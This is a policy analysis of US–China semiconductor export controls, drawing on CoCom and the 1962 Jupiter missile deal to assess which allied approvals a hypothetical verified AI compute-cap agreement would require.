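The closest thing to an equipment request came in August 2025 and concerned HBM, the stacked memory that AI processors need. Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted looser controls on it, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised by Reuters in Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). The sources were unnamed, and telling outside experts is not the same as making a demand to negotiators. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quotes one insider as saying relief would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC".

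Washington could have agreed to this request without a Korean licence, but Dutch law would have been an obstacle to the same request for Dutch scanners. Chinese negotiators presumably know this, which may be one reason they did not ask Washington for the scanners.

### Holding back on new equipment controls

Washington may have made a quieter concession on equipment by not adding new controls. The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025) carried a *Financial Times* report that Commerce officials were told to avoid tough moves on China during the trade talks. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 had called for new controls on the parts inside chipmaking machines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought officials were hesitating to write them because they feared restarting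 the trade war, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher*. His view is an informed guess about their motives, since no official seems to have confirmed that China got anything in return.

Other evidence is mixed. By February 2026 the administration had shelved a series of technology measures ahead of a meeting with Xi, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. The measures named included bans on China Telecom's American business and on Chinese-made equipment for US data centres, but not controls on chipmaking tools. In August 2025, during the talks, the Commerce Department had revoked the special status of the Korean factories in China. Rhodium Group, a research firm, attributes such contradictions to a lack of coordination, with parts of the government trying to contain China's chip industry while others treated the controls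 as something to trade.

Suspending the affiliates rule made some equipment easier to sell. Under the rule, an American toolmaker needed a licence to supply an unlisted company if YMTC or another listed firm owned at least half of it. Applied Materials told investors in October 2025 that the rule would cost it about $600 million in revenue over the next financial year. After the suspension, it could sell to such companies again unless another control applied. The Netherlands and Japan had no matching rule, so Washington could give China this relief without their consent, but the relief covered only goods subject to US law.

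### From Beijing to Shenzhen

By 2026, the Chinese government seemed less interested in relief from chip controls. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said after the May summit in Beijing that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls". MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's progress towards making its own technology. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) notes that Beijing had been restricting imports of American chips, and argues that US controls help the government push Chinese companies to buy from each other.

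Beijing did care about losing access to more equipment. On the morning Trump arrived, its foreign ministry attacked the MATCH Act as part of a "malicious" effort to hold back Chinese industry, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. Publicly, China was asking Washington not to tighten the equipment controls further, a much smaller request than lifting them. It would also be easier for allies to accept, because the Dutch government was soon asking for the same thing.

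In July China's top trade official told American counterparts of "serious concern" about new US trade restrictions (CP24, *China tells U.S. of ‘serious concern’ over latest trade restrictions*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York in September to prepare possible agreements on trade and AI (The Straits Times, *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). The meetings in Beijing and Washington produced new bodies for trade and investment, a promise of better communication about AI risks and an extension of the truce (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). None of these relaxed an equipment control.

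Days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the trade talks with China. Allied officials who deal only with the Commerce Department might therefore learn of policy changes late.

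The dispute over chips and export controls was still unresolved after Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). This was a reason for not adding restrictions on Nvidia's chips, and it does not amount to an offer to relax anything else.

The truce expires on 10 January 2027. The suspension of the affiliates rule ends the same day, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). China has also extended its own suspensions for two months, including its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.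 Scott Kennedy of CSIS, quoted by Ganglani, thinks the two sides may negotiate up to the deadline and that export controls now matter more in the dispute than tariffs.

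## Cold War precedents: CoCom's China rules and the Jupiter missiles

During the Cold War, the United States often needed an allied vote to relax export controls on China, which it did not need for the concessions it made in the 2025–2026 truce. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris where every member had a veto. An American company that wanted to sell China a controlled computer needed the agreement of France, Japan and all the other members.

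### How the committee worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members, including the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands. Eight more had joined by 1953, among them West Germany, Japan and Turkey. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, the members signed no treaty, had no legal duty to obey the committee and kept its work secret.

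American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act, a US law, let Washington cut off aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states. Washington never did, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

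CoCom kept one list of arms, one of nuclear goods and one of industrial goods with possible military uses. Most disputes concerned the industrial list. Members agreed to embargo its most sensitive items, limit the quantities of others and monitor how buyers used the rest. The embargo grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

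A company could still sell an embargoed item if it obtained an exception:

1. The company applied to its own government, which could refuse.
2. If the government supported the sale, it sent the request to Paris, where delegates met every week.
3. The other governments considered the item's performance, the buyer, the intended use and whether China or the Soviet Union could get it elsewhere. They were supposed to answer within 18 days, but could take longer.
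4. If every member agreed, the company's government could issue the licence.

CoCom members rarely vetoed requests outright, rejecting only 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, although it also submitted more requests than any other member. Another 176 requests were still pending at the end of 1977, and a long delay could stop a sale just as a veto could.

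A government could defy the committee by declaring a "national interest exception", but members did this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, a government with a difficult case avoided the committee and approached the other governments privately.

Members also needed unanimity to take an item off the list. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a 1987 study by American scientists and policy experts, called this an unnecessary obstacle. If one country insisted on keeping an outdated control, the others might nominally accept it but enforce it carelessly.

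CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves licences to each government, so no committee votes on sales of chipmaking equipment today.

### Britain ends the China differential

During the Korean War, CoCom members set up a China Committee to run a stricter embargo on China and North Korea than the one on the Soviet Union. The extra restrictions, known as the "China differential", outlasted the war. They were hard to defend because the Soviet Union could buy the goods and pass them on to China.

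Britain wanted more trade with China and increasingly used the exceptions procedure. In April 1957 the United States offered a compromise, according to *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban* (1957), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The allies could relax their China embargo if they tightened the exceptions procedure, while the United States would keep its own total ban.

The committee met in Paris on 17 May without reaching agreement. A few days later Allan Noble, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that Britain would reconsider its whole position if it could not settle the matter with Washington. "We are not going to fritter about with this problem," he said, as quoted in the newspaper report *Trade with China* (1957).

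Within two weeks, Britain had acted alone. Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that on 4 June a trade minister, Derek Walker-Smith, confirmed that the government had ended the differential and told businesses to pursue the new opportunities themselves. Other CoCom members followed that year. Britain stayed in CoCom and still restricted some trade with China, but it now treated China like the Soviet Union.

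The US government kept its total embargo until 1971, so for 14 years British, French and Japanese companies could sell China goods that American companies could not.

An ally could relax its controls first even more easily today, since it would have no joint decision to defy. But ASML depends on American parts, whereas in 1957 Washington could do little to stop a British factory from shipping British goods. A government that copied Britain would therefore probably start with servicing or older machines, which Washington might think were not worth a confrontation.

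An ally that relaxed its controls before a US–China deal could also weaken the American negotiating position, because Beijing would have less reason to accept limits on computing power in exchange for machines it could already buy. The Dutch or Japanese government might use that possibility to insist on taking part in the talks.

### Competing to sell China computers

The allies agreed to a new differential in the late 1960s, after China had begun testing nuclear weapons. It covered 42 items, according to the historian Bingyi Gong's *Computers for China* (2025). By March 1975 the allies had dropped all of them except computers. China wanted computers for oil exploration, but the United States feared it would use them to design warheads and missiles.

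One sale shows how allied governments pressured Washington. In 1974 the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American computer maker, and a French oil services company agreed to sell China a Cyber 172 computer for $6.7 million. It was to process seismic data from offshore oil surveys. Control Data applied for American permission in May 1975, and the French government pressed for a decision that September.

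American officials wanted strict safeguards against military use, but China refused on-site inspections, and the Americans settled for a much looser arrangement. The Chinese importer supplied most of the information about the computer's use in a letter, and agreed that a Control Data technician could stay on site for 18 months with only limited access to the machine. In October 1976 the United States withdrew its objection in CoCom. China received the computer in September 1979, more than five years after negotiations began.

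Other members could object to American requests too. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to let IBM sell a computer to a factory in Shenyang. The Japanese government argued that Japan should make the request, because IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine and the main parts came from outside the United States. West Germany supported Japan. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted one and the committee approved it.

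The Japanese and American governments both wanted this sale, so the dispute was about who had the authority to permit it. A similar dispute could easily arise over a Dutch scanner with American parts, even if the Dutch and American governments both wanted to sell it.

### Washington asks for easier rules

Many allied officials initially disliked the idea of treating China better than the Soviet Union. In interviews for the Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study, West German officials feared such a policy could break up CoCom. French officials thought it would make a mockery of the security interests CoCom was supposed to protect. The Soviet Union was a more important market for France than China was.

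The State Department at first tried to avoid a formal debate. In February 1979 it decided that allies should discuss sensitive sales to China directly with Washington, at the highest political level, and keep any special arrangement for China out of CoCom and NATO. But unless the rules changed, each sale of a listed item would still need CoCom's approval.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 made the allies more willing to favour China, whose government also opposed Moscow. In March 1980 the United States formally proposed to do so. Gong describes the replies:

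- Norway and the Netherlands quickly supported the proposal.
- France agreed to favour China, but also asked Washington to approve three French sales there that it had been holding up.
- Japan wanted careful safeguards against the technology spreading further.
- Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other communist country should receive the same treatment.

Despite this broad agreement, Washington and Tokyo did not approve the sale of a Hitachi computer and a comparable IBM model to China until May 1982, after two years of talks.

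The Reagan administration further relaxed US rules on exports to China. In 1981 it said it would favour exports to China at up to twice the technical level it allowed for the Soviet Union. In 1983 it moved China into the same broad licensing group as many friendly countries, although exports to China remained subject to CoCom review. Applications to export to China rose from 4,300 in 1983 to 10,200 in 1985, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987).

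According to the National Academies, CoCom's members then approved faster handling of exception requests for China at a high-level meeting on 6 and 7 February 1985 (dates from Hansard, 1985). In December they agreed to ease some exports to China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Cocom agrees to ease some export to China* (1985).

The December change expanded what officials called the "green zone", which covered certain goods in 27 categories, including computers, telecommunications equipment and chipmaking equipment. If a product's performance was within the limits for its category, the exporter's government could license it without sending the case to Paris. More advanced products still needed the committee's approval.

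The relief benefited allied companies as well as American ones. They could now re-export American-origin green-zone goods to China with a licence from their own government instead of one from Washington. The United States thus gave up some of its control over allied trade.

The reform did not end the delays. In late 1986 the American government still took more than 200 days on average to process a Chinese case that needed review outside the Commerce Department. In January 1987, 809 applications worth over $806 million had been pending for more than 60 days. Almost 20 percent were waiting in CoCom, but most were at the Commerce Department. So American officials caused more of the backlog than the allies did, even though the allies had a veto.

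The easing stopped after June 1989, when Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing. Congress later told the president to seek the other members' agreement to suspend further liberalisation. China kept much of the preferential treatment it already had, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, Washington proposed to end it by treating the former Soviet republics better. CoCom closed in March 1994.

### Getting approval without a committee

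In some ways, relaxing controls would be easier for Washington today. In 1985 any CoCom member could have blocked the green zone, even if it made none of the goods. Now the United States would mainly need to persuade the few governments whose companies make the machines it wants to offer.

But the committee also gave its members some assurance about each other. The green zone raised the limits for all of them together, so Japan did not have to worry that France would get permission to sell a computer months before it did. If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan relaxed their controls separately, each would have to trust the others to approve similar machines at a similar pace. A written understanding on performance limits could help, but no committee vote would back it.

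CoCom also gave governments an excuse for refusing sales. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* notes that Japan could cite CoCom's list when Beijing asked for something with military value. Japan's trade ministry now refuses licences in its own name, and China can punish Japan for it. A US–China agreement that relied on case-by-case Japanese licences would create the same risk each time the ministry refused one.

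Relief would also be harder to halt once it began. In 1989 any CoCom member could block a further increase in the limits by withholding its consent. Today, if Washington decided that China had broken an agreement, US allies could keep approving sales until Washington persuaded them to stop or applied US law to their machines.

The allies had a strong strategic reason to help China in 1980, because they saw it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Verified limits on AI computing would have to give them a comparable reason now. Such limits might be enough for the Dutch government to approve exports of some older scanners, but the Japanese government, which fears a war over Taiwan, would probably want more.

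### The missiles in Turkey

In 1962 the United States made a bargain over its missiles in Turkey, an ally, and hid it from the Turkish government. Turkey had agreed in 1959 to host the Jupiter missiles, which could carry nuclear warheads into the Soviet Union. The historian Nur Bilge Criss (1997) argues in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey* that Turkish leaders hoped the missiles would deter a Soviet attack, raise Turkey's standing in NATO and make continued American aid more likely.

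The Jupiter missiles had little military value by the time they arrived. They stood in fixed, unprotected positions and used liquid fuel, so the Soviet Union could probably have destroyed them before launch. In February 1961 a US congressional committee advised against building the Turkish sites. The Kennedy administration went ahead anyway, and Turkey resisted American suggestions that it give up the missiles.

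In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 27 October Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They reached an understanding that Moscow would withdraw its missiles, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months.

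Only nine people in the United States knew of the secret promise about Turkey, and Vice-President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them, according to *Some Thoughts on Turkey and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an article on the scholars' blog Duck of Minerva. Barton Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a history based on records declassified in the 1970s, calls it a "hedged promise", but the administration carried it out.

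### What Ankara was told and what it received

American officials told the Turkish government that they wanted to modernise NATO's nuclear forces by replacing the Jupiters with submarines carrying Polaris missiles, which would patrol the Mediterranean. Modernisation was not the reason for the deadline, but the change was a real improvement, since a submarine is much harder to find and destroy than a missile on a fixed launch pad.

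By late December 1962, Turkish officials were linking the removal of the Jupiter missiles to the delivery of submarines and F-104 fighter-bombers, according to an embassy telegram (American Embassy Ankara, 1962). The foreign minister, Feridun Erkin, announced in January that Turkey accepted the exchange, but the army still had to agree. The National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed much of the negotiation.

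| What Turkey wanted | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| A place for Turkish personnel on the submarines | Refused, but gave Turkish officers at NATO headquarters a role in choosing targets |
| A visible sign of protection | Sent a Polaris submarine to the port of Izmir in April 1963 |
| More F-104 aircraft, including a third squadron | Brought forward the delivery of some aircraft; its answer on the third squadron remains unknown |
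| More money to modernise its armed forces | Reversed a planned cut in military aid to $120 million and authorised equipment worth up to $150 million |

General Robert Wood, who ran the Pentagon's military aid programme, settled the main objections on a visit in March. The United States began dismantling the missiles in Turkey on 15 April and took down the last one on 24 April. It also removed the Jupiters from Italy, partly to make the withdrawal from Turkey less conspicuous.

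Turkey therefore consented and received a lot in return, but it did not know what it was consenting to. Some Turkish officials suspected this, and Erkin told the American ambassador of a "general uneasiness" in Turkey that events affecting the country might be happening without its government's knowledge. The State Department instructed its embassies to discourage comparisons between the removal of the Jupiters and the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba.

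### The effect on Turkish trust

Criss writes that a rumour of the exchange reached Turkey in the mid-1960s, probably through the Soviet embassy. The Turkish left believed it, but the conservative establishment found it embarrassing and, like Washington, denied it. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, prime minister during the crisis, told parliament that his government had learned in 1963 of an American deal with Moscow, though how it learned is still unclear. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted only in 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir to hide the agreement.

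Criss says the affair contributed to the polarisation of Turkish politics and made Turks distinguish more clearly between their obligations to the United States and to NATO. Its effects are difficult to separate from those of other quarrels, including the ones over Cyprus, opium and the legal status of American soldiers. The alliance survived, and removing the missiles may even have made Turkey safer, but people who already distrusted the United States could now cite a real event to support their view.

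### Could an ally's interests be traded away again?

The Dutch government would know about any scanner it licensed for China, but it might not know that American officials had already promised China the licence. The officials could hide their reason for asking, as they did in Turkey, and present the licence as a small commercial favour. They would be relying on Beijing to keep the secret, and Beijing might reveal the promise if the Dutch refused.

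The risk is greater for South Korea and Taiwan, because Washington could let CXMT buy American tools, or let most Chinese designers use TSMC again, without a Korean or Taiwanese licence. Seoul and Taipei would soon notice the sales but might not find out what Washington had received in return. Unlike Turkey, they might get no compensation, since American officials would not need their signature.

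A new committee with a veto would not by itself solve this problem. Turkey was a member of NATO, and in early 1963 the alliance's governing council received a formal memorandum about replacing the Jupiters. The memorandum described the replacement as modernisation and did not mention the promise to Moscow.

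## A US–China compute deal: the allied approvals it would need

In a compute deal, China and the United States would accept verified limits on AI computing power, and China might get relief from export controls in return. The two governments do not appear to be negotiating such a deal. They agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

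Researchers have proposed going much further. Their proposals depend heavily on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but mostly assume these allies would cooperate.

### What the proposals assume about allies

One of the most detailed proposals is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

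An executive council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, and each could veto any decision. The council could admit other countries or invite them to its debates. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join, either because they come to share the concern about AI or because the two powers offer them benefits or threaten sanctions.

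Under the draft, members could normally sell each other AI chips, but selling the equipment to make them would need the agreement of the whole council. The draft is stricter about equipment because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many. A country might join, build up its chip industry with foreign equipment, and then leave.

Read literally, this rule also covers sales between allies, so ASML could not ship a scanner for AI chips to TSMC or Intel if Beijing objected. The Dutch government already objects to the MATCH Act because it would let Washington dictate Dutch export policy, and it is unlikely to accept a Chinese veto, at least without a seat on the council. The draft leaves room to bargain for a seat, since it acknowledges that countries with substantial economic or military resources will join only if joining serves their interests.

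Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement for Taiwan like the one that covers its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import large numbers of the best AI chips only if an international agency found that it followed agreed safety rules. China could get looser controls by accepting verification. The scheme needs the active participation of only five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

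Belfield argues that the other four would take part because they share American concerns about China, value their ties with Washington, and would not want companies in less regulated countries to undercut their own or build dangerous AI. These are good reasons for restricting exports, but they do not show whether the same governments would relax their controls if Washington asked. Belfield was also writing before the H200 sales and the MATCH Act strained relations over chips.

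*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, but only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are most likely to decide whether allies consent. No published proposal appears to specify which equipment controls the United States and its allies would relax in return for a particular limit on Chinese computing power.

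### A hypothetical package

To see which approvals such a trade would need, suppose that China accepted a verified cap on its total AI computing power. No government has proposed the following terms. In return for the cap:

- American companies could again service machines in China's advanced chip factories, and ASML and Tokyo Electron could continue to do so.
- Chinese foundries could buy a fixed number of immersion DUV scanners of the 1970i and 1980i class.
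- Chinese companies could buy Korean HBM, except the newest types.
- Chinese designers other than Huawei could order modest AI processors from TSMC.

| Item | What Washington can lift | What an ally must approve | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing | Its restrictions on American engineers, parts and software | Dutch and Japanese licences for controlled parts and software | Future repairs, parts and updates |
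| Immersion scanners | Nothing, while the 2024 exemption covers them | A Dutch licence for ASML's machines | Undelivered orders, and servicing of delivered machines |
| HBM | The US licence requirement | Apparently nothing for ordinary sales from South Korea | Future shipments |
| Foundry access | The US licence requirement | Apparently nothing for designers that Taiwan has not listed | New orders and undelivered chips |

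The table describes the law as of early December 2026. The MATCH Act would stop the Commerce Department from ending many equipment controls on its own, and Taiwan may soon require its own permits for AI chips.

ASML and Tokyo Electron still service machines in advanced Chinese factories, including types they are no longer allowed to sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The package's resumed servicing would therefore let the American toolmakers return, while the Dutch and Japanese governments would mainly have to promise not to tighten their rules.

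Washington could also offer American machines. Nearly every Chinese chip factory depends on them, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal Are Hiding in Plain Sight*. Including them might be enough for a first, smaller agreement, though it would not get China any more scanners.

### What could be taken back

If China broke the cap, nobody could recall the scanners already there. The seller's government could only make them harder to keep running by cutting off servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron station engineers at chip factories full time to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think advanced tools would stop working within a year without this support.

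ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers are Chinese and were hired locally, so the factories could hire them directly. Parts would be a bigger problem, since a DUV scanner needs a new laser from time to time. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply one, and there is already a large trade in unauthorised parts. It is much less clear what China would do if the scanners themselves wore out.

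Cutting off servicing is therefore a slow penalty that will weaken as Chinese suppliers improve. The decision is also largely up to the Dutch and Japanese governments. The United States could block lasers and other parts made there, but Japan's Gigaphoton might fill some of those orders unless the Japanese government stopped it.

Memory and processors are easier to cut off because China would need new ones continually. It would keep those it had already received, as Huawei did with TSMC's dies. But Belfield points out that the best AI chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations soon make them outdated. China's advantage from past purchases would therefore shrink after a cutoff.

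The safest package for Washington would therefore contain HBM, foundry access and servicing but no scanners. That might not be enough for Beijing. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, Chinese negotiators will probably want scanners most, because scanners would still be useful if the deal collapsed.

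One compromise would be to deliver the scanners last and in small batches, each after a year in which inspectors found no serious violation. This would fit the Dutch case-by-case system quite well. But Beijing would have to accept the cap years before it received most of the machines, and a new Dutch government might stop approving them.

### Why new machines strain a limit on computing power

A cap on China's computing power has to count the chips that China makes as well as those it buys. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) suggested a rule to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter that would count both and aim to keep China's total at or below 10 percent of the American total. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) also argues that export rules should protect the American lead in total computing power instead of keeping Chinese buyers one chip generation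 behind.

Suppose the United States adds 100 units of computing power in a year, which allows China to add 10. The table shows how many units China could import as its own factories produced more.

| Chinese production | Imports allowed under the cap |
|---|---|
| 4 units | 6 units |
| 8 units | 2 units |
| 12 units | None, and China is already 2 units over |

Relaxing controls on machines would thus use up the room for chip sales. Nvidia would have a reason to oppose scanner sales, as would TSMC if it hoped to fill Chinese orders.

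If inspectors could count every chip, extra machines would not break the cap, because China could leave some of its capacity idle or make other products. But the machines would let China make chips faster if it left the agreement. With factories able to make 4 units a year, it could add 8 outside the cap in the first two years, and with factories able to make 8 a year, it could add 16. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft addresses this danger by letting the council limit annual chip production and by requiring equipment sales to be assessed for the risk that the buyer will withdraw.

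The effect of allowing one item in the package also depends on which others are allowed. Suppose Chinese foundries can make enough logic dies for 2 million AI processors a year, but Chinese companies can get enough HBM for only 1 million. A few more scanners would then add nothing to the supply of finished processors, while more HBM could double it. If memory were plentiful and dies were scarce, the scanners would matter more. Dutch officials reviewing a licence would need to know what Washington planned to allow from Korea, and Korean officials would need to know what it planned to allow from the Netherlands.

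A fixed cap would also become looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years China could train models under the same cap that would have required a cap nine times higher at the start. Washington might have to ask for a lower limit every few years, and Beijing would probably want more relief each time, some of which would need new Dutch or Japanese licences.

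### Counting chips in Taiwan and South Korea

The package needs little legal approval from Taipei or Seoul, but verifying the cap would be difficult without their cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. The system is feasible because few companies make advanced logic chips and HBM, and TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging.

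Inspectors could check the number of processors China declares against memory sales. Suppose a typical AI processor needs eight stacks of HBM, and the Korean companies report shipping 4 million stacks to China in a year. Chinese companies could make at most 500,000 such processors with them. If China declared 300,000, inspectors could ask where the other 1.6 million stacks had gone.

This check works only for imported memory. If CXMT began making HBM in large quantities, inspectors would need access to its factories in China. Allowing Korean HBM into China could therefore make a cap easier to verify, as long as Chinese companies still preferred to buy it. Allowing processors from TSMC could help in the same way because, unlike chips from SMIC, they leave a record outside China.

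Electronic checks could eventually reduce the need for company records. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the United States could introduce these methods in about a year, and that the methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

Checks that China could not easily defeat are further off. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An agreement reached before then would depend mostly on inspectors and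 company records.

Taiwan and South Korea could set conditions for sharing those records. Production figures can reveal how much each customer is buying, which TSMC and SK Hynix would want to keep secret. Taipei would have a more basic objection to an agency over which Beijing had a veto. It might prefer to send the figures to Washington, which already receives reports from TSMC about some customers. But Beijing would then have to trust American totals. An independent auditor could perhaps confirm the totals to both sides without showing either the customers' orders.

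Relaxing the equipment controls would depend mostly on the Netherlands and Japan, and verifying the deal would depend mostly on Taiwan and South Korea, so American negotiators would need cooperation from all four.

### Two-level games with allies at the table

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with a foreign government at one level and with people at home at the other. He called the agreements that people at home would accept a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

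Resistance at home can help a negotiator. ChinaTalk quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thanking Congress for a different bill on China because he found it useful to be able to "refer things to the Hill". China has less reason to press Bessent for a concession that only Congress can grant. But if Congress rejects too many possible terms, the two sides may have nothing left to agree on.

The American win-set, meaning the range of deals that could win approval in the United States, may already be small. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". The American AI company Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. People who hold these views would probably oppose the package even if every ally supported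 it.

The package would involve more negotiations than Putnam's two-level game. The Dutch trade minister would bargain with Washington while answering to parliament, ASML and other European governments. The Japanese government would have to consider its toolmakers and its dispute with Beijing. Unlike an American interest group, these governments can also deal with China directly. Beijing could offer them trade concessions for approving a sale, or punish them for refusing.

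Putnam also distinguished between negotiators who break a promise deliberately and those who cannot get it approved. If Washington promised scanners and the Dutch minister refused the licences, American officials might truthfully say they had tried, but Beijing would have trouble confirming it because Washington could have privately encouraged the refusal.

Each extra approval also lowers the odds of success. Suppose the four allies decide independently and each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all four agree is:

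0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

If a deal needs approval from four allies, and each is independently 80 percent likely to agree, it is still more likely than not to fail. With two required approvals, the chance that both allies agree is 64 percent. For a deal needing four approvals to have an 80 percent chance, each ally would need to be about 95 percent likely to agree.

These numbers are illustrative, and the four governments would not decide independently. If the Netherlands agreed first, Japan might worry less about Chinese anger or American criticism, and the others might follow. If the first ally has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, and each of the others has a 95 percent chance once those before it have agreed, the overall chance rises to 69 percent. If all four would always make the same decision, it is 80 percent.

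Links between decisions can also make agreement harder. More machines for Chinese memory makers would please Tokyo Electron and worry SK Hynix. Opening TSMC to Chinese designers might reassure people in Taipei who want China to depend on the island, but it would reduce Chinese demand for chips from factories that buy Dutch and Japanese tools. If each of the four allies still has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the worst case is that no two refuse in the same situation. All four would then agree only 20 percent of the time.

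Washington could improve the odds by separating the parts of the package. If the Dutch refused the scanners, the HBM sales could still go ahead in return for a smaller Chinese concession. No single ally could then veto the whole package. Beijing might object that it could end up with only the least valuable parts.

### Terms that might win consent

Early consultation would be the easiest condition for Washington to meet. Before mentioning scanners to China, American officials could ask the Dutch minister which machines, customers and safeguards might pass the Dutch test. The minister could at least rule out requests with no chance of approval, such as one for EUV. Washington could then offer Beijing its support for a certain number of applications instead of guaranteeing the machines. The main risk is a leak, because Beijing could drive a harder bargain if it knew what the allies were willing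 to approve.

Existing forums may not suit these talks. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The group could discuss the security risks of a sale, but it would be an awkward place to seek approval for one. Separate talks with the four governments would probably be more discreet.

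**Equal treatment of companies** would have mixed effects for the allies. Japan would want it for new machines, because it would prevent Applied Materials from starting to sell a type of tool to China while Tokyo Electron waited for permission to sell a comparable one. For servicing, it would let American companies back into a business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors never had to leave, so Congress might value it more than the allies would. A common start date and common performance limits would be fairer than giving each country a fixed share of sales, which could also turn the talks into a dispute over market share.

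**Protection from retaliation** would have to cover retaliation by both Beijing and Washington. China could promise not to punish an ally for refusing or suspending a licence, and it could remove some existing measures, such as those against Japanese companies, before any machines arrived. But it could still break the promise and cite another reason for punishing the ally. The United States could add some protection by committing to help the affected ally, for instance by buying its goods or finding substitute supplies, though this could be expensive.

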